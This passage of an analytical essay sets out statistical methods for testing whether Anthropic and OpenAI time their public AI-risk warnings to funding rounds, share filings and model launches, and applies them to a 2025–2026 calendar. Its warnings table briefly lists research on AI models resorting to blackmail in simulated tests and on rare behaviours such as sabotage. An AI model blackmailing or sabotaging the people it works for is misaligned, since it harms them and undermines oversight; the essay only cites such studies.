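If an investigator counts a warning as near an event when the two are no more than 14 days apart, each event has a 29-day window, made up of the day itself and 14 days on either side. In a study covering 700 days, a random day has a 29/700 chance, or about 4.14 per cent, of falling in a particular event's window, and a 95.86 per cent chance of missing it. With 24 events on independent random dates, the chance of missing all of them is 0.9586 to the power of 24, or about 36 per cent. A randomly dated warning therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of falling near at least one event. This is the chance coverage, and the earlier example of likelihood ratios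 used it for randomly dated warnings.

For *m* events, a window of *w* days on either side and a study of *T* days, the formula is:

chance coverage = 1 − (1 − (2w + 1)/T)^m

The table applies it to a 700-day study.

| Events in 700 days | Within 3 days | Within 7 days | Within 14 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 23% | 40% | 67% |
| 24 | 21% | 41% | 64% | 89% |
| 40 | 33% | 58% | 82% | 97% |

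With 40 commercial events and a window of a month before and after each, almost any warning would fall inside a window, even if its timing had nothing to do with the events.

The formula is only an approximation, because real events don't fall on independent random dates. Coverage is lower than the formula gives when events bunch together and their windows overlap, and higher when a company spaces them out. Twenty-four evenly spaced events with 29-day windows would cover 696 of the 700 days, and no test of timing could then detect clustering. Model launches come close to this. With a new model every five weeks, the middle of the range AFP reported, the windows of 14 days either side of launches would by themselves cover 29 days in every 35, or 83 per cent. An investigator with a real calendar should therefore count the days that fall in at least one window.

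### When 18 out of 24 is unremarkable

A critic collects 24 warnings from those 700 days and finds that 18 of them, or 75 per cent, fell within two weeks of one of the 24 events. This is weaker evidence of strategic timing than it seems, because about 15 would fall there on average if the dates were random.

The simplest test assumes that each warning independently has a 64 per cent chance of falling near a commercial event. A company that chose its dates at random would then have about an 18 per cent chance of placing at least 18 of its 24 warnings near an event. To get below the usual 5 per cent threshold, the critic would need 20 of the 24 warnings to fall near an event, or 23 if there had been 40 events.

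Even this binomial test overstates the evidence for the accusation, because it treats the 24 warnings as separate decisions when warnings come in runs. Suppose 21 of the 24 were near an event. Under the binomial test, that would happen by luck only about 1 per cent of the time. But if the warnings were really eight runs of three, and each run fell wholly inside or outside a window, then seven of the eight runs were near an event, which would happen by luck about 15 per cent of the time.

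Merging repeated warnings reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because a frightening incident or a hearing can prompt several different warnings in the same week.

The 5 per cent threshold also assumes that the critic settled on a 14-day window before she saw the dates.

### Fixing the events and the window first

Someone who has not seen the dates of the warnings should compile the list of commercial events from a written rule. The rule might include only funding rounds above a certain size, share filings and flagship model launches, because each extra category makes it more likely that a warning will fall near an event by chance. A critic who adds partnerships and office openings after seeing the warnings will find more matches whether or not anyone timed the warnings, and a defender can bias the result the other way by deciding afterwards that a particular funding round was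 too small to count.

The window should match the accusation. If warnings are supposed to attract investors, they have to appear before investors commit their money, which usually happens before the company announces the round. Anthropic's June paper came out after the company had announced its $65 billion round, so it can't have helped to raise that money, though it might have influenced people who bought shares in November. A two-sided window counts such a paper as a hit for both events. The theory suggested earlier, that talk of losing control rises and talk of job losses falls before a share offering, used the sixty days beforehand. With a one-sided window, the investigator replaces 2w + 1 in the formula with the number of days in the window. But sixty-day windows before eight funding rounds would cover about half of a 700-day period.

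### Shifting the calendar

A permutation test handles runs of warnings without anyone having to decide where one run ends and the next begins. The most suitable version here is the circular shift. The investigator keeps the commercial events fixed and moves every warning forward by seven days, with warnings that pass the end of the 700-day period re-entering at the start. She then counts how many warnings fall near an event. She repeats the shift and count for every whole number of weeks up to 99.

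She now has 100 counts, 99 from shifted calendars and one from the real calendar. If 12 of the 100, including the real one, are at least as high as the real count, the p-value is 12 per cent. This is the probability of a count at least this high if the timing of warnings is unrelated to commercial events. Because all the warnings move together, three that fell in the same week still do. Moving them by whole weeks also keeps each warning on its original weekday, which matters because companies seldom publish at weekends.

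This test fails if the company has been growing. Suppose both its warnings and its launches are twice as frequent in the second year as in the first. In the real calendar, the busy year for warnings is also the busy year for launches. Most shifts break that match, so the real count will look high even if the company never coordinated the two. We can correct for this by splitting the study period into quarters and shifting the warnings within each quarter separately. This loses some precision, but the correction is needed because we can be sure these companies are growing.

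Placebo tests check whether the method finds patterns where there should be none. The investigator repeats the procedure using funding rounds from an unrelated industry. If AI warnings cluster around those too, she has probably found a seasonal habit, such as companies avoiding announcements in August. She can also keep the real events and replace the warnings with statements nobody would bother to time, such as notices about office hours or changes to a help page. If those cluster too, the company publishes more of everything when it is busy.

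### Counting warnings week by week

A count model does several of these jobs at once. The investigator counts the warnings in each week and fits an equation, usually a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts of fairly rare things:

log(expected warnings) = a + b × funding + c × launch + d × hearing + e × rivals' warnings + log(all statements)

"Funding" is 1 in the weeks before a funding round and 0 in other weeks, and "launch" and "hearing" work the same way. The model uses rivals' warnings from the previous week because a warning from the same week might be a reply to the company being studied. The number *b* measures how much the number of warnings in the weeks before funding rounds differs from that in other weeks, after controlling for the other terms. A *b* of 0 means no difference, and a *b* of 0.69 means twice as many warnings.

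Controlling for the total number of statements a company issues can change the result. Suppose a company issued 24 warnings in 100 weeks, 10 of them in the 30 weeks before funding rounds and 14 in the other 70. The rates are 0.33 and 0.20 a week, so warnings were 1.67 times as frequent before funding rounds. But if the company issued 50 statements of all kinds in those 30 weeks and 70 in the other 70 weeks, warnings made up a fifth of its statements in both periods. Warnings were more frequent before funding rounds only because the company issued more statements overall.

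That refutes the idea that the warnings are special, but it does not fully refute the accusation, since a company might talk more about everything, including risks, because it wants money. Investigators should report the result with and without the final term, and with and without the control for hearings. Controlling for hearings will hide the effect of a company timing its warnings to influence legislators, which is what Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing.

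### Knowing what the test could have found

The same invented company's 24 warnings are too few to show whether it warns more often before funding rounds. Its rate before funding rounds was 1.67 times its rate at other times, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.7 to 3.8. The data are compatible with the company warning somewhat less often before funding rounds, and also with it warning almost four times as often.

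A power calculation, done before data collection, gives the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. If 80 per cent of a company's warnings fall near commercial events, compared with 64 per cent of random dates, a binomial test on 24 independent warnings would detect the difference only about 46 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take roughly 50 independent warnings, or many more if the warnings come in runs. A null result from a small sample is therefore very weak evidence against the claim, and both sides should be told this before the test is run.

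Researchers can get more data by pooling several companies, with a separate baseline for each company and each week. The weekly baselines account for anything that made the whole industry nervous at once. Researchers can then test whether a company that is raising money warns more than its rivals do in the same week, which is much closer to the accusation than counting how often warnings coincide with commercial events.

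### Launches need their own test

Release-driven disclosure puts safety reports on launch days, so the investigator should run a separate test that excludes launches and the reports that accompany them. This removes some of the critic's dramatic examples but makes any remaining clustering easier to detect. Suppose 16 of the 24 events were launches. With a 14-day window, the other eight cover about 29 per cent of the calendar, compared with 64 per cent for all 24. If 14 warnings remain after the launch-day reports are removed, about four would fall near one of the eight events by chance, and eight or more would do so only about 2 per cent of the time.

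A company could still exploit a launch by scheduling it to suit investors or by making the accompanying report more frightening than the test results warrant. The report's date can't show this, but comparing launches using the codebook's scores for severity and certainty might. If a company's reports on models with similar test results are more alarming when the launch precedes a funding round than when it doesn't, the difference would need an explanation. I expect this comparison to be suggestive at best, because there are few launches of each sort and newer models tend to be more dangerous.

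### Dates that somebody else chose

All of these tests share a weakness. The company chooses the dates of both its commercial events and its warnings, and progress in the laboratory can prompt both. Researchers in finance and political economy who faced this problem have looked for dates that the speaker could not control.

In *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, Lang and Lundholm (2000) studied a 1992 sample of 41 small industrial firms that were already listed and were about to sell more shares. The firms made many more announcements starting six months before the offering, especially of the kinds over which they had the most discretion. The increase tended to be largest where existing shareholders were also selling. The frequency of forward-looking statements, which securities law discouraged, did not change.

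Because firms choose when to sell shares, Lang and Lundholm compared them with similar firms that were not selling and controlled for current and future earnings. They also found that the firms that talked most had larger price falls afterwards, which is what hype would produce. For AI, the comparison would be with a rival that is not raising money in the same months. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, describes a possible pair. In September 2026 Altman called a stock market debut "ill-advised" while Anthropic pressed on with its own, and both companies' leaders were calling for a slowdown. If the offering drove Anthropic's warnings, they should have diverged from OpenAI's from then on. But this is only one pair, and OpenAI's reasons for waiting may also have affected what it said.

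Ahern and Sosyura's *Who Writes the News?* (2014) studied the news that bidders put out during secret merger talks. When a company buys another with its own shares at a fixed exchange ratio, a higher share price during the talks means that it hands over fewer shares. The bidder therefore gains from good news in a period that the public doesn't know about at the time, but that researchers can later reconstruct from the merger documents. Ahern and Sosyura found that such bidders put out more positive news during the talks. They compared them with bidders that had a floating exchange ratio, who had less to gain at that point.

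In *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018) raise the objection that a company might choose to pay in shares because it already expects good news, but they note that Ahern and Sosyura ran many tests to answer it. For AI companies, the private period to look for is the negotiation before a funding round. A prospectus lists a company's private share sales over the previous three years, so Anthropic's should help to date those sales, and court documents or investors' own accounts may show when the talks began.

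Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a later study of 381 all-cash mergers between 2000 and 2017. The researchers assumed that talks took place in the three months before each announcement and compared the tone of the buyers' press releases in that period with the tone before and after. During the assumed talks, the releases became more negative or more positive, whichever was likely to lower the price of the company the buyer wanted. The study is relevant to warnings because it shows that firms will release negative news when it benefits them.

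Edmans and colleagues came closest to using dates that nobody could have manipulated. Companies often pay chief executives in shares or options that vest, or become theirs to sell, about three years after the grant. In 57 per cent of the months in which shares vested, the chief executive sold some. A board granting shares could hardly have known which month would be full of news three years later, so the vesting date is a good predictor of when the executive wants a high price, and one that doesn't depend on that month's news.

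In the months when vesting predicted a sale, companies released 0.57 more discretionary news items, such as product announcements, which is 20 per cent of the monthly average. They released fewer in the month before and the month after, which suggests that executives had moved news from one month to another. Earnings announcements and annual meetings, which served as a placebo because executives have much less control over their dates, showed no change. The effect appeared for positive news but not for negative or neutral news, and it held up in a Poisson model. Edmans and colleagues estimated the average chief executive's gain at only $21,040 a year, so a small benefit does not rule out strategic timing.

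The design Edmans and colleagues used will suit Anthropic now that it is listed. Lock-up agreements usually bar insiders at a newly listed company from selling shares for about six months, and they set the end date in advance. Later vesting dates will also be on record. Investigators can test whether voluntary warnings rise or fall before these dates and do the opposite in the months on either side. They would need to replace the word lists that Edmans and colleagues used to judge tone, because those lists would count "our model could break into most banks" as bad news.

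*Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2018) tested whether the Israeli army timed attacks for days when American television was covering other events. The dates of these events came from political and sports calendars. *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017) reports that Israel carried out attacks on 53.2 per cent of days before major scheduled events, such as presidential inaugurations, and on 38.7 per cent of other days. Neither Palestinian attacks nor Israel's targeted killings, which the army considered too urgent to postpone, showed this pattern.

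For a study of warnings, Durante and Zhuravskaya's most useful check was to separate foreseeable events from unforeseeable ones. An earlier version of their paper (2015) looked at days when a few big stories dominated the news. Words suggesting disasters appeared in 46 per cent of the headlines when there had been no Israeli attack the day before, and in 12 per cent when there had been one. This is consistent with attacks being timed to foreseeable news, since nobody can schedule an attack for the day before an earthquake.

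The same check works for AI companies. Warnings that cluster before a scheduled Senate vote might be strategic, but if warnings cluster before an unforeseeable event, such as a sudden market crash, something is wrong with the test. Crowded news days are less useful for separating strategic warnings from sincere ones, because a company would avoid publishing on election day whether it wanted free advertising or sincerely wanted people to hear about the danger. Hearings have a similar drawback. It helps an investigator that legislators choose the dates, but a worried scientist also has good reason to speak up in the week when legislators are listening.

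### Silence before a share sale

American securities law is another outside constraint, because it limits what a company can say before selling shares to the public. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (Shroff, Sun and colleagues, 2013) explains these rules, which lawyers call the gun-jumping provisions. A company may not offer shares before it files a registration statement, and the SEC interprets "offer" very broadly. Anything that draws the public's attention to the company before the sale can count, whatever the company intended. A sincere essay about catastrophic AI risk could in principle break the rule, even if its writer never thought about the share price.

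This restricted time is called the quiet period. No statute defines when it begins, but it is generally taken to run from when the company first contemplates an offering until the sale is complete. Since 2005 a safe harbour has protected statements made more than 30 days before the filing if they don't mention the offering. A confidential draft does not count as the filing, so Anthropic and OpenAI were both in the vaguer, earlier part of the quiet period when they published their June papers.

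Shroff and colleagues studied share sales before and after the 2005 reform, whose date no company had chosen. They compared listed companies making 792 share sales between 2003 and 2008 with 792 similar companies that were not selling. Before the reform, sellers said less than usual in the 90 days before filing. Afterwards they returned to their normal level, issuing about 36 per cent more forecasts and 17 per cent more press releases in those 90 days than under the old rules. The largest established companies, which the reform freed almost completely, kept talking up to the filing date. The others talked more until 30 days before it and then stopped.

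Although the companies released proportionately more good news after the reform, Shroff and colleagues found no sign that share prices later fell back, as they would have if the news had been hype. They warn that this part of the test had limited power. The firms Lang and Lundholm studied did seem to hype their shares, but they sold them in 1992, before Congress tightened corporate reporting rules in 2002. Both studies cover companies that were already listed, so neither result applies directly to an initial public offering.

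An AI company that stops issuing warnings before a share sale may be following legal advice, or it may think talk of catastrophe would put buyers off. Critics will be inclined to believe the second explanation and companies will give the first, but the silence alone doesn't show which is right. It also doesn't support the claim that the earlier warnings were marketing, because a company that thought its warnings attracted investors would want to keep issuing them, though the law might prevent it.

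Two comparisons could help show whether a company has gone quiet for legal reasons or to protect its share price. The rules restrict hopeful forecasts at least as much as frightening ones, so if a company stops publishing frightening forecasts but still publishes essays about curing disease, lawyers are probably not the reason. Legal restrictions on a newly listed company generally end about 25 days after its shares start trading, whereas insiders care about the price for at least as long as they are waiting to sell, so a much longer silence would suggest concern about the price.

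Companies may also move their warnings into financial filings instead of stopping them. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company told would-be investors its products could pose "existential risk to humanity". An investigator who counted only essays and interviews could therefore record few warnings in autumn and miss the filing's 90 pages about risk. Filings need a separate count from essays and interviews.

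The rules may soon change again. Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Transformative Rule Changes To The Registered Offering Process* describes a proposal of 19 May 2026 that would extend to most companies the freedom to communicate that only large established issuers have now. A week later the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said he would also welcome reform of the gun-jumping rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). If the SEC relaxes those rules before OpenAI lists, researchers will be able to compare what OpenAI and Anthropic said before their offerings under different rules. They would also need to include other AI companies that listed before and after the change, because OpenAI and Anthropic differ in far more than when they sold their shares.

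## What is known about when AI companies have issued warnings

OpenAI and Anthropic announced eleven funding rounds, share filings and share sales between January 2025 and November 2026. Sixteen of their best-known warnings from that period fall near these events about as often as random dates would. The warnings fall near model launches somewhat more often than random dates would, but this could be due to chance. Sixteen warnings are enough to illustrate the method, but a finished study would need many more.

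### The commercial events

Under a fixed rule, the first table includes announced rounds in which a company sold new shares, filings for a public share sale, and the first day of trading. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) gives dates for the rounds, mostly from the companies' own announcements. Anthropic announced its own draft filing, and *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026) reported OpenAI's.

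For launches up to March 2026, the table follows the list in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). They compiled it to study how share prices respond to new models, so they had no reason to pick dates that would suit either side of this argument. The table adds the main launches from April through June 2026, where it ends.

| Quarter | Anthropic: funding and share sale | Anthropic: main launches | OpenAI: funding and share sale | OpenAI: main launches |
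|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 3 Mar: $3.5 billion round | 24 Feb: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 Mar: $40 billion round | 27 Feb: GPT-4.5 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | None | 22 May: Claude 4 | None | 14 Apr: GPT-4.1; 16 Apr: o3 and o4-mini |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 2 Sep: $13 billion round | 29 Sep: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 7 Aug: GPT-5 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | None | 24 Nov: Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 12 Nov: GPT-5.1; 11 Dec: GPT-5.2 |
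| Jan–Mar 2026 | 12 Feb: $30 billion round | 5 Feb: Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 Feb: SoftBank agrees to invest $30 billion; 31 Mar: $122 billion round | 5 Mar: GPT-5.4 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 28 May: $65 billion round; 1 June: draft filing | 7 Apr: Claude Mythos; 16 Apr: Claude Opus 4.7; 28 May: Claude Opus 4.8; 9 June: Claude Fable 5 | 8 June: draft filing | 23 Apr: GPT-5.5 |
| Jul–Nov 2026 | 26 Oct: public filing; 19 Nov: first day of trading | Not listed | None | Not listed |

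Some of these choices are debatable. The table omits a further instalment that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, paid OpenAI on 1 October 2026, because SoftBank had agreed to it in February. It also omits investments bundled with supply deals, such as Microsoft and Nvidia's investment in Anthropic in November 2025.

### The warnings

The second table lists statements in which a company or one of its leaders named a serious harm from AI, with repeats merged. It leaves out statements that came with an event, such as launch-day safety reports, the announcement of Mythos, and Amodei's promise on the first day of trading to take "as long as is necessary" over safety, which DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports. The prospectus should be counted separately because the law requires it to discuss risk.

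| Date | Warning | Within 14 days of a funding or share-sale event? | Within 14 days of a main launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| April 2025 | News item on rare AI behaviours such as sabotage | No | No |
| 28 May 2025 | Amodei tells Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | No | Yes, 6 days after |
| 20 June 2025 | Research on models that resort to blackmail in simulated tests | No | No |
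| 27 Aug 2025 | Report that a criminal used Claude to attack at least 17 organisations | Yes, 6 days before | No |
| 13 Oct 2025 | Clark's "deeply afraid" essay | No | Yes, 14 days after |
| 13 Nov 2025 | Report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude | No | Yes, 11 days before |
| 26 Jan 2026 | Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* | No | Yes, 10 days before |
| 4 June 2026 | Favaro and Clark's paper on self-improving AI | Yes, 3 days after | Yes, 5 days before |
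| 10 June 2026 | Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Yes, 9 days after | Yes, 1 day after |
| Sept 2026 | Head of alignment science agrees that AI could kill humanity | No | Not counted |
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| June 2025 | Altman says whole categories of jobs could vanish | No | No |
| 18 June 2025 | Post on the danger of AI helping to make biological weapons | No | No |
| 6 Nov 2025 | *AI Progress and Recommendations*, on the risks of superintelligence | No | Yes, 6 days before |
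| 10 Dec 2025 | Post on the cyberattack skills of coming models | No | Yes, 1 day before |
| 8 June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki's plan, with a body that could slow AI down | Yes, same day | No |
| Sept 2026 | Leaders call for a slowdown | No | Not counted |

These warnings are famous, so the list is probably biased towards the accusation, as a newspaper sample would be. Nobody coded the texts with the company and date hidden. Some dates also take work to establish. Peterson notes that the web page for Anthropic's paper on self-improving AI shows an update from 18 September 2026 but not the original publication date, so an investigator needs press reports or archived copies to date it to 4 June.

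### How many fell near an event

Windows of 14 days either side of Anthropic's seven funding and share-sale events cover 170 of the 699 days. The total would be 203 days, but some windows overlap and the last one runs past the end of November. A warning issued on a random day would therefore have a 24 per cent chance of falling in a window, slightly below the 26 per cent that the formula for randomly scattered events gives. The windows around OpenAI's four events cover 116 days, or 17 per cent.

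| Events counted | Period | Coverage, Anthropic | Coverage, OpenAI | Warnings near an event | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding and share sales | Jan 2025–Nov 2026 | 24% | 17% | 4 of 16 | 3.4 |
| Funding and share sales | Jan 2025–Mar 2026 | 19% | 16% | 1 of 11 | 2.0 |
| Funding, share sales and main launches | Jan 2025–Mar 2026 | 41% | 46% | 7 of 11 | 4.7 |

Over the whole period, four warnings fell near a funding or share-sale event, compared with about 3.4 expected by chance. Chance alone would produce four or more about 46 per cent of the time. Three of the four came in a single week in June 2026, which provoked the latest round of accusations. In the fifteen months to March 2026, only one of eleven warnings came within a fortnight of a funding announcement.

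A stricter, one-sided test counts a warning only if it came on the day of an event or in the preceding fourteen days. Two of the sixteen warnings meet that standard, Anthropic's August 2025 report on cybercrime and OpenAI's plan of 8 June 2026, and 1.9 would be expected by chance.

Counting launches as well as funding events changes the result somewhat. Seven of the eleven earlier warnings fell near one or the other, against an expected 4.7, and chance would produce seven or more about 14 per cent of the time. One of the seven, Clark's essay, only just qualifies, because it came out exactly fourteen days after Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counting three smaller Claude launches that Borri and colleagues left out would raise the share of days near an Anthropic event from 41 to 52 per cent without adding any warnings to the seven.

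Warnings may also come near launches because new models bring new dangers, and excluding warnings issued on launch day doesn't rule out this explanation. For example, OpenAI posted about the cyberattack skills of its upcoming models a day before it released GPT-5.2.

*The Adolescence of Technology* shows why the window has to be fixed in advance. The essay came out 17 days before Anthropic announced its $30 billion round, so it falls outside the 14-day window. Widening the window to 17 days would add a hit, but it would also raise the number of hits expected by chance from 3.4 to 4.0. Similarly, counting the Microsoft and Nvidia investment as an event would make the November 2025 report on hackers a hit, but it would also increase the coverage.

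A more serious problem, which Peterson points out, is that investors may have negotiated well before the public announcement. SoftBank reached its agreement with OpenAI more than a month before OpenAI announced the completed round. Talks for Anthropic's February 2026 round were probably under way when Amodei published his January essay. Better dates for such talks could raise or lower the count.

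Sixteen warnings are too few to support a firm conclusion. Seven would have had to fall near a funding or share-sale event for the result to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the companies were twice as likely as chance to warn at those times, a sample this size would reveal it only slightly more than half the time. The dates of the warnings therefore do not support the strong version of the accusation, that warnings regularly accompany fundraising, but a modest tendency could easily have gone undetected.

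### The Financial Times word count

In June 2026 the Financial Times compared how much the two companies talk about risk. Washington had just barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and some technologists blamed the company's own warnings for the ban. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), which republished the newspaper's article, describes the method. Reporters collected official statements, social media posts and articles by each company or its chief executive. They calculated how often listed terms related to risk, regulation or restrictions appeared, including "harmful", "dangerous" and "misaligned". They also used sentiment analysis, software that scores text as positive or negative.

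In 2026, about 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei were on the lists, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and Altman. Three of the words appeared as follows.

| Word | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 336 | 30 |
| Vulnerability | 128 | 10 |
| Safeguard | 121 | 33 |

Anthropic's writing was mostly positive in tone, but less so than OpenAI's. It used risk and regulation words about half as often as in the same period in 2023. The April 2025 news item on rare behaviours had about three times as much negative language as Amodei's June post on policy, which was published days before the ban.

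The rate per 1,000 words is more useful than the raw counts because it adjusts for how much each company writes, just as a timing test has to adjust for the total number of statements. Here the adjustment makes little difference to the comparison between the companies. Anthropic used the three words in the table 585 times and OpenAI 73 times, a ratio of 8, which is almost the same as the ratio of their overall rates. The two companies probably published similar amounts of text, if the three words make up a similar share of each company's total.

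The unit of analysis matters more. If all three words were on the Financial Times's lists, a rate of 5 per 1,000 implies that the Anthropic sample contained at least 117,000 words. *The Adolescence of Technology* runs to about 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), so it could make up as much as a sixth of the sample. If it used risk words at twice the company's average rate, it would account for up to a third of Anthropic's risk words, although a study of timing would count it as one warning.

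The words also differ in meaning. "Safeguard" is usually meant to reassure, and "vulnerability" appears whenever Anthropic describes Mythos's skill at finding software flaws. Searching for terms about regulation would pick up a company asking for a law as well as one describing a catastrophe.

### What a halving means

Anthropic was worth a few billion dollars in 2023 and $965 billion by the end of May 2026, while the share of frightening words it used fell by about half. This counts against the simplest version of the investor-appeal explanation, in which a company that knows fear attracts investors uses more alarming language as it seeks more money.

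A critic could reply that a young company without much revenue needs a dramatic story and an established one doesn't. That is reasonable, and it predicts that the company used the story most in its early funding rounds, which can be tested against the 2023 dates. But the critic has to make this prediction before checking the dates. Otherwise a doubling could be explained just as easily, since a company with more money at stake could be expected to push its story harder.

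The fall also weakens the regulatory explanation. Anthropic had much more to protect from smaller rivals in 2026 than in 2023, and the Financial Times's lists included words about regulation, so a campaign to shape regulation in its favour should have raised the rate. The company could still have focused on a few well-placed essays, such as Amodei's in June, which a yearly average would hide.

The halving in the rate of risk words also doesn't fit easily with the idea that the company warns because it keeps finding new dangers, since its models became far more capable over those three years. But in early 2023 Anthropic had barely begun to let selected customers use Claude, and a company with few products mostly writes about research and policy. By 2026 it had customers, software updates and hiring news to write about. If its total output grew fivefold while the rate halved, the number of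 risk words would have risen two and a half times. The published figures don't include the 2023 word totals, so they don't show whether the number of warnings rose, fell or stayed the same.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 while using words about danger at about an eighth of Anthropic's rate, so it did not need to talk about danger often to attract investors. Fear might still be part of Anthropic's appeal, since it presents itself as the careful company, but showing that would require evidence from its investors and customers rather than word counts.

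### The fortnight in June 2026

The warnings and share filings of early June also came around the same time as product launches. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, the day it announced its $65 billion funding round, and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the day after OpenAI published its plan. On 10 June Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for binding regulation and argued that transparency was no longer enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* (2026) adds that both companies were trying to attract developers. Anthropic raised the usage limits for its coding tool by half until mid-July, and OpenAI offered business customers two free months of its coding tool.

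All three June warnings count as hits in the calendar, but they fit the marketing claim much less well when the critic has to specify who they were for. Anthropic had already raised the $65 billion, and nobody could buy its shares on the stock market until 19 November (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*), 24 weeks after the paper came out. Anthropic had not yet set a price or decided how many shares to sell, and described the filing as giving it "the option to go public". A company trying to raise its share price in November would do better to issue a warning in October. OpenAI had still not listed by the end of November.

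The warnings may have had a longer-term purpose, such as building a reputation for candour before lawyers limited what the company could say. That would fit Marcus's second reading, in which the talk of a slowdown is a response to public hostility. Under that reading, the company would make its statements early in the process and offer restraint rather than boast about power. The June papers contain both offers of restraint and boasts about power.

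A critic has to choose the direction before looking at the data, so June can't confirm the version of the accusation that it inspired. The earlier months are a cleaner test, and they had one hit in eleven. June does show how crowded the companies' calendars have become. Together they made eight announcements about money, models or filings in the spring quarter, and Anthropic had four launches in nine weeks.

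### Amodei's hopeful essay and his fearful one

Defenders of the companies cite Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* because he wrote this hopeful essay while Anthropic was looking for investors. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* calls the essay an "optimistic blueprint" for curing diseases and ending poverty.

The essay appeared on 11 October 2024, more than two weeks from any large funding round. The next large round in the calendar came 143 days later, on 3 March 2025. On 22 October, the investor Bessemer Venture Partners published its reasons for backing Anthropic, but it had presumably decided to invest before the essay came out. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same day, eleven days after the essay. The claim that this was a fundraising essay depends on private talks whose dates are not public.

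The essay is still a counterexample to the prediction that companies make fearful statements during fundraising. But it is consistent with the claim that they tell investors whatever makes AI seem important, because a promise to cure most diseases also makes AI seem important.

Its sequel is more fearful. In the blog post *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, madplay explains that the first essay described a civilisation that handles the risks well and uses AI properly, while the second considers what happens if AI arrives before society is ready. The second appeared on 26 January 2026, a little over two weeks before a $30 billion round. The hopeful essay thus came out during one period of fundraising and the fearful one shortly before another. Two essays with opposite moods can't establish a rule in either direction, and citing only one of them would bias the conclusion.

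The two essays also fit a more ordinary account, that Amodei has for years believed AI could bring both large benefits and large dangers, and writes about each in turn. The second essay came out the week after he attended the World Economic Forum in Davos, when politicians and business leaders were already talking about AI. Wanting an audience would explain that date whether or not he had investors in mind. Kahn found the essay's remedies more worth reading than its warnings, which people don't usually say about writing meant to frighten them.

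### The retreat on jobs

In spring 2026, both chief executives, Altman and Amodei, softened their warnings about job losses. Altman told Matt Comyn, the head of Commonwealth Bank in Australia, that he was "delighted to be wrong about this". According to The Decoder, Amodei argued that when AI does 90 per cent of a job, people concentrate on the remaining 10 per cent and become about ten times as productive.

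Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast about corporate communication, shared reporters' suspicion of a link to the coming share sales. He told Axios that AI executives' predictions were "part fundraising" and probably a little ego. He was describing executives who now speak to several audiences at once, which is a plausible reason to drop a message that pleases employers but frightens voters.

The two executives may instead have changed their forecasts because of the evidence. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that has tracked AI's effect on jobs, had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI. An honest forecaster who had predicted large job losses by 2026 should have changed his mind at about that point, whether or not he was about to sell shares. The executives' behaviour therefore fits both explanations. An investigator could try to separate them by checking whether independent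 economists who had predicted heavy job losses, but had no shares to sell, also backed down that spring. If they did, evidence would be the simpler explanation. If only the two executives did, the share sales would look more important.

The earlier calendar allows a small test of the claim that companies keep quiet about jobs when they need money. Amodei gave his most prominent warning about jobs on 28 May 2025, 86 days after one funding round and 97 days before the next. Altman gave his in June 2025, more than eight months before SoftBank's next agreement. Both warnings came well away from fundraising, as the claim predicts, but this is hardly evidence, because two random dates, one for each company, would both miss the funding windows about 63 per cent of the time.

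Under the fixed-direction rule, the result therefore depends on what each critic predicted. A critic who had written down in advance that companies warn louder before a listing should record the retreat on jobs as a miss. One who, before May 2026, had predicted reassurance about jobs could record a hit. The combined theory, that talk of losing control rises while talk of job losses falls, needs testing on new dates. Researchers could use the sixty days before Anthropic's first day of trading, from 20 September to 18 November 2026, and code every statement from that period now. They could do the same for OpenAI if it goes public.

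## Measuring whether warnings benefit the company

The calendar shows when the companies warned, but the accusation also assumes that the warnings benefit them. If a company is publicly traded, economists can test this with an event study, which compares the change in its share price after an announcement with the change that would probably have happened anyway. Every warning in the calendar came before Anthropic listed its shares, so investigators also need indirect evidence from other companies' shares and from experiments on the people the warnings might impress.

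### How an event study works

MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997) is a standard introduction to the method. A researcher first sets the event date, the day investors learned of the warning, and an event window around it. The window usually includes the next day, because a company may publish after the stock market has closed. The researcher then chooses an estimation window, an earlier period of trading that shows how the share normally behaves, such as the 120 trading days before the event window. If this period included the event, a large reaction would distort the estimate of normal behaviour.

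She uses the estimation window to fit the market model, which relates the share's daily return (its percentage change in price) to the return of the whole market:

R = a + b × market return + noise

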